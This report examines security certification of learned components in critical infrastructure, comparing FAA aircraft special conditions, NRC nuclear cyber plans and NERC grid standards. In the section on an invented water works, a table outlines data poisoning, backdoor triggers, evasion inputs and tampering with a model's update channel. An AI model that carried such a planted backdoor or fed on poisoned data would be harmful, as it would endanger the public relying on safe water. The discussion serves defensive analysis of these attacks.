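# Security certification conditions for AI systems in critical infrastructure

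## What is being certified, and against what

Critical infrastructure consists of the facilities and networks that supply services a society cannot do without for long, such as drinking water, electricity, transport and medical care. Authorities must approve much of the equipment in these systems before it enters service, and in several sectors the approval now covers deliberate attack as well as breakdown. Operators have begun to install software that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. This raises the questions of what security conditions such software should meet before approval, and whether conditions written for one site can be reused at others.

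Most of the computers concerned are operational technology (OT), programmable devices that monitor or directly change something physical, such as the controller that opens a valve or the screen from which an operator supervises a pumping station. Engineers often sort these devices using the Purdue model, which places sensors and actuators at level 0, local controllers at level 1, supervisory systems at levels 2 and 3, and ordinary business networks at levels 4 and 5. According to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight partner agencies, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and large language models at levels 4 and 5. The component that needs approval is therefore more likely to be a modest predictive model than a chatbot.

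A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from parameters, which are numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the component's outputs fit past data. Neural networks and the ensembles of decision trees common in industry are learned components. An inspector can read the rules of a conventional controller line by line, but reading the program that runs a learned component reveals much less, because the component's behaviour depends mostly on its parameters.

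### Learned components already in service

K-water, South Korea's state water company, reports AI treatment plants at 43 sites. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) describes how the company doses coagulant, the chemical that makes dirt clump together and settle. Sensors measure the temperature, acidity, turbidity and conductivity of the incoming water. A clustering step assigns the water to one of ten types, regression models predict the injection rate, and the system doses automatically and corrects itself from feedback. Across the plant, the algorithms recompute every one to five minutes, using models that K-water fitted to one to three years of data. Operators who worked from laboratory tests and reference tables needed more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change in the water. K-water says it saves nearly $7 million a year. Leaders of the American Water Works Association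 (AWWA) visited the company's Hwaseong plant and also describe AI that runs inlet valves, chemical dosing and filtration. Their account supports K-water's description of the system but not its savings figure.

Control-room staff at NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, use a machine-learning solar forecast when they decide how much reserve capacity to hold, according to NESO's *How solar is providing secure, clean and affordable energy to Great Britain*. The forecast comes from Quartz Solar, a tool from the non-profit Open Climate Fix that combines satellite images and weather data to predict solar generation up to 36 hours ahead. *AI powered solar forecasting helps UK grid operator reduce balancing costs* (pv magazine, November 2025) described the tool as newly deployed.

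A wastewater plant in Pima County, Arizona, falls in between. A model there recommends chlorine doses, and an operator accepts or declines each one. Wastewater Digest's *Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations at wastewater plants*, an article by two engineers at the firm Jacobs, reports a 49% cut in disinfectant feed and an operator acceptance rate of nearly 100%. The engineers present the acceptance rate as a sign of trust, and it may well be one. It is less reassuring for security, because an operator who accepts almost every recommendation will probably accept a manipulated one too, unless another instrument gives a reason for doubt.

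### An invented water works

At a hypothetical municipal water works, whose parts all resemble something in use, a neural network forecasts how much chlorine the incoming water will need and proposes a dose. Chlorine reacts with contaminants, and the amount left afterwards, the free chlorine residual, is a key measure of disinfection. NSF's *Inexpensive monitoring process powered by machine learning could aid in water treatment* explains that operators of small rural plants must often estimate the dose that will leave a satisfactory residual. Conventional feedback control responds to present conditions and cannot anticipate a rapid change in demand, so plants often keep a generous margin of chemical, according to Water Online's (2026) account of a trial of predictive control at a wastewater plant.

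The network's proposed dose goes to a limiter before it reaches the dosing pump. The limiter uses fixed rules to cut any dose above a set maximum. It has no learned components and stays the same when the network changes. It prevents overdoses but does not correct doses too low to disinfect the water.

The network is a frozen model, meaning its parameters do not change while it runs. Each quarter the works sends its recent records to the supplier, which retrains the network on them and returns a new version. Retraining corrects for drift, the model's loss of fit as the river, the season or the treatment process changes. This keeps the forecasts accurate, but four times a year it also puts into service a version that nobody had examined when the works was first approved.

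### Protection from accident and from attack

CISA and its partners use "safety" to mean physical safety, which requires that an OT system not harm people or property. Security means keeping information and information systems confidential, intact and available. In practice, safety engineering deals mostly with accidents and security engineering with adversaries, and the two need different evidence. An engineer can estimate how often a sensor fails and design for that rate, but an adversary looks for a condition that makes the system fail and deliberately creates it. Suppose the water-works network gives a dangerous answer to one in a million naturally occurring inputs. That rate might be acceptable for safety, but it would be very weak evidence of security if an attacker could find one of those inputs and supply it repeatedly.

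Accidental errors and deliberate attacks can cause the same physical harm. Under-chlorinated water may result from unnoticed drift or falsified training records, and a test for drift will not necessarily reveal the falsification. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024) warned that the machine learning standards then in preparation covered unintentional errors but not attacks. The association's argument applies well beyond aviation. Even a nearly defect-free implementation of a model is not enough, because the training data and the development environment are both sources of risk.

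The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by what the attacker must control: the training data and its labels, the parameters, the inputs in operation, the source code, or only the ability to send the model queries. This classification is convenient for certification because ordinary access control (passwords, permissions, barriers between networks) works by denying people this kind of control. The table applies the classification to the waterworks.

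| Attack | What the attacker does at the water works | What access control addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Adds or alters training records so that the retrained network misjudges demand | Break-ins to the data store, but not false readings from a genuine sensor |
| Backdoor | Plants behaviour that appears only on a chosen trigger, such as a rare pattern of flow and temperature | Outsiders, but not someone at the supplier with legitimate access to the training code |
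| Evasion | Chooses inputs that make the unaltered network propose a wrong dose | False data sent over the network, but not interference with the water at the sensor |
| Theft of the parameters | Copies the file, or reconstructs the model from its answers | Copying, but only partly reconstruction, since an authorised user can also send queries |
| Replacement of the parameters | Swaps the approved file for another | Most of the problem, if the system also checks the file's integrity |
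| Tampering with the update channel | Alters the new version on its way from the supplier | Most of the problem, if the works verifies the sender and a digital signature, but not a bad version that the supplier has signed |

Backdoors deserve a closer look because the invented works outsources the training of its model every quarter. The attacker normally needs control at two stages, first to plant the pattern in the training data and later to present it to the model in operation, and NIST knows of no other attack that requires both. But an attacker can also plant a backdoor through the source code, and NIST singles out the case where the owner has outsourced the training.

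Access control protects least against evasion attacks. In one of NIST's examples, researchers misled a classifier by putting black and white stickers on road signs, without logging in to anything. Stealing a model does not change how it works, but it makes evasion easier because an attacker who has the parameters can calculate effective inputs instead of guessing.

NIST's taxonomy leaves attacks on the surrounding computer platform to conventional cybersecurity. Certification conditions should therefore draw on both, because the taxonomy alone could miss many attacks through the update channel and conventional practice alone would miss evasion attacks at the sensor. CISA and its partners likewise advise that access control, auditing and encryption still apply to AI systems, which also face attacks specific to AI. Testing is needed to show how well defences against those attacks work, because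 NIST finds no security proofs for widely used learning algorithms.

### What counts as certification

CISA and its partners describe every action in their document as voluntary, which makes the document guidance. Following it may improve a plant a good deal, but a plant cannot pass or fail it, so there is no result to show a customer or a regulator.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's international vocabulary, defines certification as a third party's statement that an object fulfils specified requirements. A third party is independent of the provider and has no interest in the object as a user. When the provider issues the same statement about its own product, it is called a declaration. So if the supplier of the dosing network writes that its product resists data poisoning, it has made a declaration, however good its evidence. In an audit, the auditor gathers information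 and judges objectively how far the object meets requirements fixed in advance. The result may be a list of faults and no certificate.

The ISO/IEC vocabulary does not fit public authorities well. It counts regulators that enforce product law among the organisations that represent users, which makes their checks second-party activities, and it has no term for a second party's statement of conformity. On a strict reading, an aviation authority's "type certificate" is arguably not certification. Everyday regulatory usage is wider and suits infrastructure better. In that usage, certification is a formal finding that a product, site or organisation meets stated requirements, made by an authority or an accredited body (one whose competence and impartiality another body has confirmed).

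A certificate also has a scope and a lifetime. Its issuer can repeat the checks at intervals, which ISO/IEC calls surveillance, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the object no longer meets the requirements. The interval matters for a learned component. An issuer that examined the water-works network once a year would miss three of that year's four versions.

### Product, installation, organisation

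ISO/IEC allows almost anything to be the object of an assessment, including a design, a service or a person. Three objects matter most for infrastructure.

Product approval applies to a design. In aviation, the authority reviews the maker's evidence and grants a type certificate if the design meets the safety objectives. For the dosing network, the product would be the software together with one set of parameters. This approach is efficient because one examination can serve many buyers. But the examiner does not see the buyer's plant, so they cannot know whether a stranger can reach the sensors or whether someone has set the limiter's maximum too high.

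Approval of an installation covers one product as fitted in one place, with its own connections and surroundings. An assessor at a water works would look at which instruments feed the network, who can reach it from outside, and what happens to the chemical dose if it stops. The findings are concrete, but most do not apply to other works, which have different pipes, staff and network diagrams.

Approval of an organisation covers how a company works. The Aerospace Industries Association gives the example of aircraft maintenance firms, which must show that they have the right tools, processes and resources, and licensed staff. The equivalent for the network's supplier would cover how it protects the records it receives, who may start a retraining and how it tests a version before sending it out. The approval can remain valid after a retraining, because the process stays the same when the parameters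 change. Because it covers only the process, it includes no finding about any particular version.

Learned components blur the line between product and installation. The Jacobs engineers stress in Wastewater Digest that their models work because they rely on each plant's operating history rather than generic benchmarks. Two plants that buy the same product would therefore run different parameters from the first day. A product certificate that fixes the parameters covers only one of the plants. If it leaves them open, it covers both, but the examiner has not seen the values that determine the dose. A product certificate alone seems unable to avoid this problem, which causes most of the difficulty in writing reusable conditions.

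### Three questions for every regime

The regimes that already approve the cybersecurity of aircraft, power stations, industrial controllers and medical devices developed separately and use few of the same terms, but they can be compared by asking the same three questions of each.

- What does the approval name? It may be a design, a numbered version, a site or a company, and whatever it leaves unnamed can change without anyone having to ask.
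- What does someone examine at the installation? Some authorities send an assessor to look at the connections as built, and others accept the maker's assumptions about them.
- What happens after a change? The holder of the approval may have to apply again, may follow a plan that the authority accepted in advance, or may simply decide that the change is too small to matter. For the water works, the answer settles whether each quarter's new parameters go into service on the authority's judgement or on the supplier's.

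## Aircraft networks: the same security conditions issued design by design

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes cybersecurity conditions separately for each aircraft design, although the text is now nearly the same each time. It has done this since 2009, according to the FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024), which proposes replacing the practice with a general rule. The conditions were written for aircraft networks and do not mention learned components, but they are a useful precedent because the FAA has applied them to dozens of designs, and readers can see which parts carry over and which have to be worked out again.

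An aircraft approval applies to a specific design. A company that wants to change a type-certified model applies for a supplemental type certificate, which covers the change. Electronics suppliers use these supplemental certificates to fit modern communications to older aircraft.

### From application to certification basis

The FAA's rules for airliners and larger business jets, which it calls transport category airplanes, are in part 25 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR). Each application has a certification basis, which is the list of specific rule versions the design has to satisfy. Under section 21.101, the list for a modified aircraft comes from the rules named in the model's existing type certificate or from those in force on the date of application. The FAA can also agree to earlier versions.

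Under section 21.16, the FAA prescribes special conditions when it finds that the existing rules lack adequate or appropriate safety standards for a design because of a "novel or unusual" feature. These conditions become part of the certification basis, so the applicant must meet them along with the ordinary rules. They are meant to establish a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing rules, not to raise the general standard.

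The FAA can publish proposed conditions for comment before adopting them, as it did for the Airbus A350-900, a new airliner whose networks connected to systems needed for safe flight. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2014) records that the agency published its proposal in December 2013, received no comments and adopted the text unchanged the following July.

The FAA decides whether a feature is "novel" by comparing it with the technology part 25 was written for, not with what other manufacturers are doing. An internet connection on an airliner can therefore still count as novel in 2026, long after such connections became common, because part 25 still does not cover them.

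### Honeywell's modification of the Boeing 757-200

On 20 March 2025 Honeywell applied for a supplemental type certificate to install a new digital architecture in the Boeing 757-200 airliner. The FAA published its conditions for the installation in the Federal Register on 1 June 2026 (*Special Conditions*, 2026).

The novel feature of Honeywell's architecture is that it may connect the airplane control domain and the airline information services domain to outside networks, with which both previously had very limited contact. These two groups of systems perform functions that the aircraft needs for safe operation and maintenance. They could be connected to the airline's own networks, wireless devices, the internet, satellite services and electronic flight bags, which are portable devices that replace a pilot's paper charts and manuals. The FAA's concerns include viruses and worms, user errors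 and intentional sabotage.

The agency imposed three conditions:

1. Honeywell must protect the aircraft's electronic systems from access by unauthorised sources outside the aircraft, including any access that maintenance work might open up.
2. Honeywell must ensure that it identifies and assesses security threats, and that it implements effective protection against all adverse impacts on safety, functionality and continued airworthiness (the aircraft's fitness to fly throughout its service life).
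3. Honeywell must establish procedures that allow the operator to keep the aircraft airworthy, including after later modifications that may affect the approved security safeguards.

Nothing in these conditions is specific to Honeywell's equipment, and they name no encryption method, test or pass mark. The text is therefore easy to reuse, but an outsider can learn little from it about what Honeywell had to do, because a word like "effective" has no definite meaning until the FAA and the applicant agree on the evidence. Chemical Facility Security News' *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026), a post on a specialist blog, explains that the FAA typically puts the technical detail in a means-of-compliance document, which sets out for the applicant and the inspectors what the agency expects to see.

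The conditions took effect on the day of publication, without a prior comment period. The FAA accepted comments until 16 July and could still have changed the text in response. It had already published the substance of the conditions for comment several times and received no substantive comments, so it found under 14 CFR 11.38(b) that new comments were unlikely and prior notice was unnecessary.

That silence is weak evidence that the text is good. Companies may find the conditions acceptable, or the conditions may be so broad that they leave little to dispute until someone has to agree on a means of compliance.

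### A standard text without general force

The FAA states at the end of the Honeywell document that its action "is not a rule of general applicability" and affects only the applicant. That statement is in tension with the FAA's reason for skipping prior comment, which is that conditions with the same substance have appeared many times before.

The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2025) for Universal Avionics, another electronics supplier, contains the same three conditions as the Honeywell document. They differ only in the capitalization of two words. The descriptions of the novel feature also match almost word for word, although Universal Avionics was installing a different product, a data transfer unit.

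The two statements are legally compatible. The wording is standard, but each set of conditions applies only to the applicant and designs that the FAA names. If a competitor designed the same feature for the 757, Honeywell's conditions would not apply to it, and the FAA would have to issue another set.

Some special conditions can be reused for other aircraft models. If Honeywell later applies to put the same feature into another model on the same Boeing type certificate, the conditions will apply to that model too. The Universal Avionics conditions apply more broadly, to every aircraft on an approved model list attached to one supplemental type certificate. The company may amend the certificate to add other makes and models. The FAA left out models whose own type certificates already carry special conditions against external access, so no model on the list receives a second set.

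An approved model list is probably the closest existing equivalent to a security condition that carries over from one installation to another. It applies to a single applicant and a single product, and the applicant must still show that each listed aircraft, as changed, meets the applicable rules.

### External and internal access

The FAA uses one text of its security conditions for attackers outside the aircraft and another for attackers inside it. In December 2018 it issued both on the same day for the Airbus A330, which was to receive equipment that exchanges flight and maintenance data. The A330's internal text (Federal Register, 2018) differs in several ways from the external text in the Honeywell document.

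| Point of comparison | External access (Boeing 757-200, 2026) | Internal access (Airbus A330, 2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the threat | Unauthorised sources outside the aircraft, including access that maintenance may cause | Unauthorised sources inside the aircraft |
| Permitted approach | Protection | Isolation or protection |
| Threat assessment | The applicant must ensure that it identifies and assesses threats | The conditions do not ask for one explicitly |
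| Accidental changes | The conditions do not mention them separately | The design must prevent inadvertent changes as well as malicious ones |
| Harm to prevent | All adverse impacts on safety, functionality and continued airworthiness | All adverse impacts on equipment, networks and other assets required for safe flight and operations |
| Duties after approval | Procedures for the operator, covering later modifications | The same |

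The choice between isolation and protection mainly affects the evidence an applicant must provide. An applicant that isolates a control network can show that the network has no connection to the cabin, and an inspector can check this against the wiring and the design. An applicant that connects the two has to argue that its defences will hold, which requires assumptions about what attackers can do. The text on external access does not offer isolation as an alternative, presumably because the modification is meant to connect the aircraft to outside networks.

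The wording of the internal-access conditions has also persisted. The A330 conditions repeat those issued for the A350-900 in 2014 with only trivial changes. On 18 June 2026 the FAA issued internal-access conditions for Honeywell's modification of a business jet, the Dassault Falcon 900EX. PolicyRisk's *FAA Adds Cyber Rules for Luxury Jet Networks* summarises them as requiring isolation or protection and the prevention of inadvertent or malicious changes, terms that match the older text.

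### How an applicant shows compliance

The FAA first issued these security conditions for the Boeing 787 and says it has since issued them in every new transport category certification project and for relevant design changes. The published conditions are short because the detailed work happens elsewhere. In the early projects, the detail was in issue papers, which the FAA uses to describe a significant technical or regulatory question and track its resolution. The issue paper set out the agency's security positions, the applicant wrote a certification plan that met them, and the FAA approved the plan.

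RTCA, a US body that develops aviation standards, later published guidance that could serve the same purpose across many projects. DO-326A describes the security process an applicant follows during certification. DO-356A provides methods for carrying it out, such as ways to assess risk. DO-355 covers the period after certification, when the operator has to keep the protections working. Companies asked to use these standards as their means of compliance, and the FAA now accepts cybersecurity standards from RTCA and other standards bodies.

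This arrangement lets the FAA keep a three-sentence requirement unchanged for years while experts at RTCA update the methods for meeting it. But it only works if a suitable standard exists. Before RTCA published its guidance, the FAA and each applicant had to work out the method project by project.

*Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a July audit by the US Government Accountability Office, describes the current certification process. The applicant proposes a means of compliance and gives the FAA a risk assessment, design data and a description of the interfaces. FAA engineers review the aircraft's architecture and determine how to address the risks. The applicant must mitigate any potential risk to the agency's satisfaction before certification. The applicant then assembles a prototype aircraft with all systems in place and tests whether the protections work as intended. The FAA approves the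 test plans in advance and reviews the results before making its decision.

The approval then covers every aircraft that conforms to the design. This is reasonable because two aircraft with the same approved modification have largely the same equipment and internal connections. A test at one waterworks would be much less informative about another, because their equipment and dosing network parameters would differ.

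### From repeated conditions to a proposed rule

The FAA concluded that a single set of standards would suit connected aircraft better than repeated special conditions. In December 2014 its Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee, which brings in outside experts, accepted the task of recommending one. In August 2016 a working group of US and international specialists from industry and government submitted unanimous recommendations that included draft wording for a rule.

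Europe acted on them first. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had taken part in the working group and had also been relying on special conditions. It proposed amendments in February 2019 and finalised them on 1 July 2020, adding cybersecurity provisions to its specifications for products including large and small aircraft, rotorcraft, engines and propellers. EASA has since addressed machine learning in a separate special condition.

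The FAA published its proposal on 21 August 2024. A new section 25.1319 would require applicants to protect an aircraft's equipment, systems and networks from "intentional unauthorized electronic interactions" that may harm safety. Applicants would have to identify and assess the security risks, mitigate them as necessary, and provide procedures and instructions for maintaining the protections. Sections 33.28(n) and 35.23(f) would impose equivalent requirements on engine and propeller control systems. For engines and propellers, the FAA has until now used issue papers rather than special conditions to explain how applicants could comply with existing rules.

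The FAA also explains what it expects in practice:

- The applicant performs a risk analysis that identifies every threat condition associated with the system, its architecture and its internal and external interfaces.
- It assesses how severe the effects would be and how likely an attacker is to exploit each vulnerability.
- It installs one or more layers of protection, or introduces process controls, to deal with the vulnerabilities that matter for safety.
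- It writes the maintenance procedures that will keep those protections in place.

The applicant must consider systems "separately and in relation to other systems", because an attack can spread from one to another. The duty covers only threats to the aircraft's safety. A device that handles passengers' credit cards may need protection for other reasons, but it falls under this rule only if it could affect systems that matter for safety.

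The proposed rule is broader than any one special condition because it covers both internal and external access and extends to engines and propellers. However, part of its wording is softer. The external-access conditions require protection from "all adverse impacts", while the proposed rule requires mitigation "as necessary for safety, functionality, and continued airworthiness". The FAA says the level of safety would stay the same and applicants would generally still need to meet the substance of the special conditions. If so, the new wording would matter little in practice, though an applicant could more easily argue for leaving a minor risk untreated.

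The definition of an unauthorised interaction also limits the scope of the conditions. It includes malware but excludes physical attacks such as electromagnetic jamming, and it might also exclude an evasion attack that reaches a learned component through a genuine sensor. A second audit, GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (September 2026), found that the FAA had identified jamming and spoofing (sending false signals) as threats to US airspace but had not finished assessing the risks or how to reduce them. It also found weak authentication in the applications that pilots and others use to exchange text messages, which could let an attacker, for example, send a fake clearance cancellation.

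#### Why the FAA prefers a general rule

The agency's main argument is that repeated special conditions could produce inconsistent criteria across projects and authorities, which adds complexity, cost and time for applicants and regulators.

The published conditions barely differ, so they offer little support for the first half of that argument. Any differences between projects are probably in the issue papers and compliance plans. The proposed rule would not remove those differences by itself, because the FAA intends to keep the same methods of compliance. Its draft advisory circular, a guidance document, refers to the standards applicants already use and describes them as one acceptable way to comply among others.

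The case for matching other authorities' rules is stronger. A company that wants approval in both the United States and Europe must satisfy both sets of standards. Where the standards differ, the company may need exemptions, findings of equivalent safety or further special conditions. EASA's provisions have been in force since 2020, so a matching US rule would give manufacturers one set of requirements to meet.

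Cost is a minor consideration, at least for the government. The FAA issued 68 cybersecurity special conditions between 2013 and 2022, and estimates that each takes about 170 hours of staff time and costs $13,498 to process. Assuming it would otherwise issue the same number over the next ten years, the agency estimates that not having to issue them would save it roughly $92,000 a year. The estimate excludes any saving for applicants because the FAA had no data on their costs, which it asked them to supply.

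The FAA also concedes that it may occasionally need cybersecurity special conditions after it adopts a general rule. A general rule covers the features known when it is written, and special conditions remain available for later ones. The proposal therefore suggests a plausible life cycle for a security condition, in which the authority tries a text on individual designs, industry develops a standard for meeting it, and the authority then turns the text into a rule. In aviation, the first two steps have taken more than fifteen years and the last is unfinished.

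#### Status of the proposal

Chemical Facility Security News reported on 1 June 2026 that the FAA had not sent a final rule to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews major regulations before publication. In its July audit, GAO still described the text as a proposal. The FAA appears not to have published a final rule by early October 2026, and it was still issuing special conditions that summer, as it did for the Falcon 900EX.

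The FAA seems to favour the same approach more widely. In June, *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* (Ryan, 2026) reported on a proposal to fold frequently used approvals into the part 25 standards. The FAA has also used the "unauthorized electronic interactions" wording in a proposed rule for drone manufacturers, according to *Hacker No Fly Zone*, a commentary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

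### Keeping the safeguards in place

An aircraft designed to be secure can become vulnerable if mechanics leave a port open or an airline connects the wrong laptop. The third special condition therefore requires procedures for the operator. Many of these belong in the instructions for continued airworthiness, which the holder of a design approval provides so that owners can keep an aircraft, engine or part fit to fly. Under the 2024 proposal, makers would give the security instructions to the first owner and make them available to later operators, who would have to follow them.

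For engines and propellers, the proposed instructions would also cover transfers of control software, monitoring software and data between the aircraft and ground systems. The FAA specifically mentions these transfers because reprogramming and data exchange can themselves create vulnerabilities. The quarterly delivery of a retrained network to the water works carries a similar risk.

If a special condition depends on action by the airline, the airline must also have an aircraft network security program. GAO describes a program that covers maintenance of the internal networks and external connections, access control, analysis of safety-related cyber incidents, and reporting. The airline checks its own compliance and assesses threats annually, and the FAA monitors the program as part of its oversight of the fleet.

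In effect, the FAA divides the installation in two. The aircraft's internal design is the same across a fleet, so one approval covers it. Laptops, ground networks and staff vary between airlines, so each airline manages them under its own program. A similar division might suit a waterworks, but the part that varies between sites would be much larger.

The third condition covers later modifications that may affect the approved security safeguards. It is well suited to a new antenna or network link, but it is unclear whether it applies to a new version of a model. Suppose a supplier replaced the parameters of a model on board an aircraft and left every firewall, lock and password unchanged. Aviation's ordinary rules on design changes would still apply, but the supplier could argue that the security condition required nothing further because the safeguards were untouched.

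For its July audit, GAO drew up a list of key practices from federal and industry standards, including reassessing a system when someone modifies it. It found that the FAA's special-condition process and proposed rule fully addressed all of them. The finding is about procedure, since the auditors compared documents and processes with the list and did not try to break into an aircraft.

There is little evidence about how well the conditions work. The FAA's system for tracking safety problems had received three reports of cyber-related issues, and FAA officials told the auditors that none involved an intentional unauthorised interaction. GAO also knew of no successful cyberattack on avionics, the electronic systems that control and monitor an aircraft, and GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2020) had reported a similar record six years earlier. The conditions may be working well, or few capable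 attackers may have tried. In 2024, Congress required the FAA to set up a process and timeline for regularly screening software-based systems for signs of compromise.

### Bombardier's network ports

When the FAA finds an unsafe condition in aircraft already in service, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct it. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives* (2026) includes one for certain Bombardier business jets. Discrepancies in the locking features on some of the jets' network interfaces could have let someone connect without approval, though the directive reports no attack.

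Canada's aviation authority ordered a correction in January 2025, and that July the FAA sent an order directly to known US owners and operators. In February 2026 the FAA published its order as a rule, which extended it to anyone who had not received the order directly. As with Honeywell, the FAA did not invite comments first, but for the opposite reason. It considered the risk too serious to wait, and believed that inviting comments before operators had fixed their aircraft would harm transportation security.

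For the repair, owners must install locks using an FAA-approved method within six months of the order taking effect for them. The FAA estimates one hour of labour at $85 and $802 in parts, or $887 per aircraft. The order affects 1,313 aircraft on the US register, which brings the total to about $1.16 million.

A directive like this depends on good records. The FAA could identify the affected jets by model and serial number, and the same physical repair suited them all. If a supplier discovered a backdoor in one version of a dosing network, a regulator would need to know which works ran that version. The repair might also differ between sites, because each would need a clean replacement fitted to its own data.

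Even a cheap repair can take years to reach every aircraft. The FAA gives credit for work done under Bombardier service bulletins dated as early as 20 July 2022, so instructions for fitting the locks existed by then. Owners who first learned of the order from the published rule had until 4 September 2026 to comply, more than four years later.

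## Nuclear plants and power grids: security judged site by site

Each licensee, the company that holds a US nuclear power plant's operating licence, must have its own cybersecurity plan, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must approve it. A plant cannot rely on a security approval that another plant obtained for the same equipment. Operators of the North American power grid instead all follow the same written standards, and auditors check afterwards whether they did.

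### The plan for a nuclear plant

The nuclear rule, section 73.54 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 73.54), dates from 2009 and appears in eCFR, the government's online copy, as *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*. It requires a licensee to provide "high assurance" of adequate protection against cyberattacks up to the design basis threat, the NRC's official description of the adversary a plant must withstand. Licensees may choose their methods, but they must protect against attacks that would damage the integrity or confidentiality of data or software, block access to systems, or disturb their operation.

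The licensee first analyses its computers and networks to find the ones it must protect. These include systems associated with safety, physical security and emergency preparedness, and support equipment whose compromise would harm any of those functions. The industry calls the individual devices critical digital assets. In 2014 the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, petitioned for a narrower scope, and the NRC (2021) denied the petition. A longer list means more work for licensees, because every device on it needs controls, records and a new evaluation when someone modifies it.

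Next, the licensee chooses security controls. Plants typically write their site-specific plans from published guidance, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026). The NRC publishes Regulatory Guide 5.71, and the industry publishes NEI 08-09, which NEI (2023) describes as a template for the plan with a catalogue of controls. An NRC history of Regulatory Guide 5.71 traces its controls to the set that NIST publishes for federal computer systems with the highest security needs. NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2023) announced the guide's first revision, which added references to industry guidance on identifying critical digital assets.

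For each asset, a licensee using NEI 08-09 can apply the listed control, substitute a measure that protects equally well, or show that the attack path does not exist at its plant. For example, locking users out after several wrong passwords could be dangerous on a panel that operators need in an emergency, so the plant might keep that panel in a guarded room instead. Such substitutions let the licensee adapt security to the site, but they depend on good records. In an addendum to its template, NEI acknowledged that thin documentation had made it hard for inspectors to tell whether an asset was actually unprotected.

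The NRC then reviews the plan. Its instructions to reviewers, NRC (2010), list the topics a plan must discuss, including continuous monitoring, vulnerability scans, change control and configuration management. The plan must also account for conditions at the site, but the licensee does not have to submit its site-specific analysis or detailed procedures for approval. NRC staff examine those in periodic inspections. In practice, then, the agency approves a document based largely on a shared template, and much of the scrutiny of the actual installation comes later.

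### Changes without prior approval

Before a licensee modifies a critical digital asset, it must itself evaluate whether the plant will still meet the rule's protection objectives. Section 73.54 does not require the licensee to wait for the NRC's agreement.

Under 10 CFR 50.54(p), a licensee may change its cybersecurity plan without prior approval if the change does not reduce the plan's effectiveness. Otherwise it must apply for a licence amendment. NRC staff have applied a similar test to shared industry guidance. Lee (2019), an NRC official, reported in a presentation that the NEI addendum on substitute controls did not constitute a "decrease in the effectiveness" of licensees' plans. A finding like that presumably saves each plant from arguing the same point separately.

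Suppose a nuclear plant used the dosing network from the invented water works to control the chlorine that stops organisms from clogging its cooling water pipes. Retraining the network each quarter would probably not change the plan, which describes how the plant handles modifications in general. The licensee could then put the new parameters into service based on its own evaluation, unless the NRC's separate rules on changes to safety equipment required approval.

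### What the NRC changed in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, President Trump ordered a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations. The NRC page that tracks the work gives 18 months as the deadline for final rules, which means late November 2026. The security proposal, NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), appeared on 26 June and was open for comment until 27 July. It would keep the basic approach of section 73.54 but make several changes around it:

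- A second revision of Regulatory Guide 5.71 would remove about 19% of the controls and let licensees take credit for good practices they already follow. The agency released the text among NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026).
- The NRC would drop its separate requirement to report cybersecurity events. No licensee has ever made a report under it, because plants have used the general channels for safety and security events instead.
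- Reviews of the cybersecurity program would no longer depend on the schedule for physical security reviews.
- Applicants for new plants under the older licensing rules could choose an alternative cybersecurity rule, section 73.110.

Section 73.110, eCFR's *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, could matter most for learned components. The NRC wrote it for plants licensed under Part 53, a framework for advanced reactors adopted in March 2026, and it grades protection by the consequences of an attack. Drake (2026), of Sandia National Laboratories, describes the broader trend as a move from "asset-focused" to "function-focused" cybersecurity. Under this approach, a licensee might be able to show that simpler equipment would prevent serious harm even if a neural network gave the worst possible answer, instead of proving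 that the network resists every manipulated input, which nobody can currently do. The limiter at the water works provides half of that protection, since it stops only overdoses.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objects to the June proposal as a whole. Its *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues that the proposal aims to save reactor owners money and would make plants more vulnerable. The effect on cybersecurity is harder to judge, because the 19% figure does not show whether the cut would remove duplicated paperwork or useful barriers.

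The proposal appears not to have become final by early November 2026, so the existing section 73.54 still applies to operating plants. The NRC has finished other parts of the overhaul, including new procedures for contested licensing hearings (National Law Review, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). A separate rule in force since 29 April has made some cybersecurity approvals quicker, because a licence amendment on cybersecurity no longer needs its own environmental assessment (National Law Review, *NRC Amends and Expands NEPA Categorical Exclusions for Routine Licensing Actions*, 2026).

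FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that another of the new rules lets applicants rely on analysis and test data from reactor demonstrations by the Departments of Energy and Defense. The NRC says it will still evaluate each commercial project independently. Similarly, the supplier of a learned component could test the model's training process once, and each site's assessor could decide how far the results apply there.

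### Common standards for the grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the grid's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States. Operators keep records, which auditors later use to check compliance with each requirement. Violations can lead to fines. Operators do not submit a security plan for approval before they start work, and the auditors do not certify the installation.

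Operators rate their systems as high, medium or low impact according to the harm a compromise could do to the grid. The detailed configuration requirements apply to high- and medium-impact systems. NERC's *CIP-010-1*, the first version of the configuration standard, exempted systems that the NRC regulates under a section 73.54 plan, so a nuclear plant would not have to satisfy both regimes for the same device.

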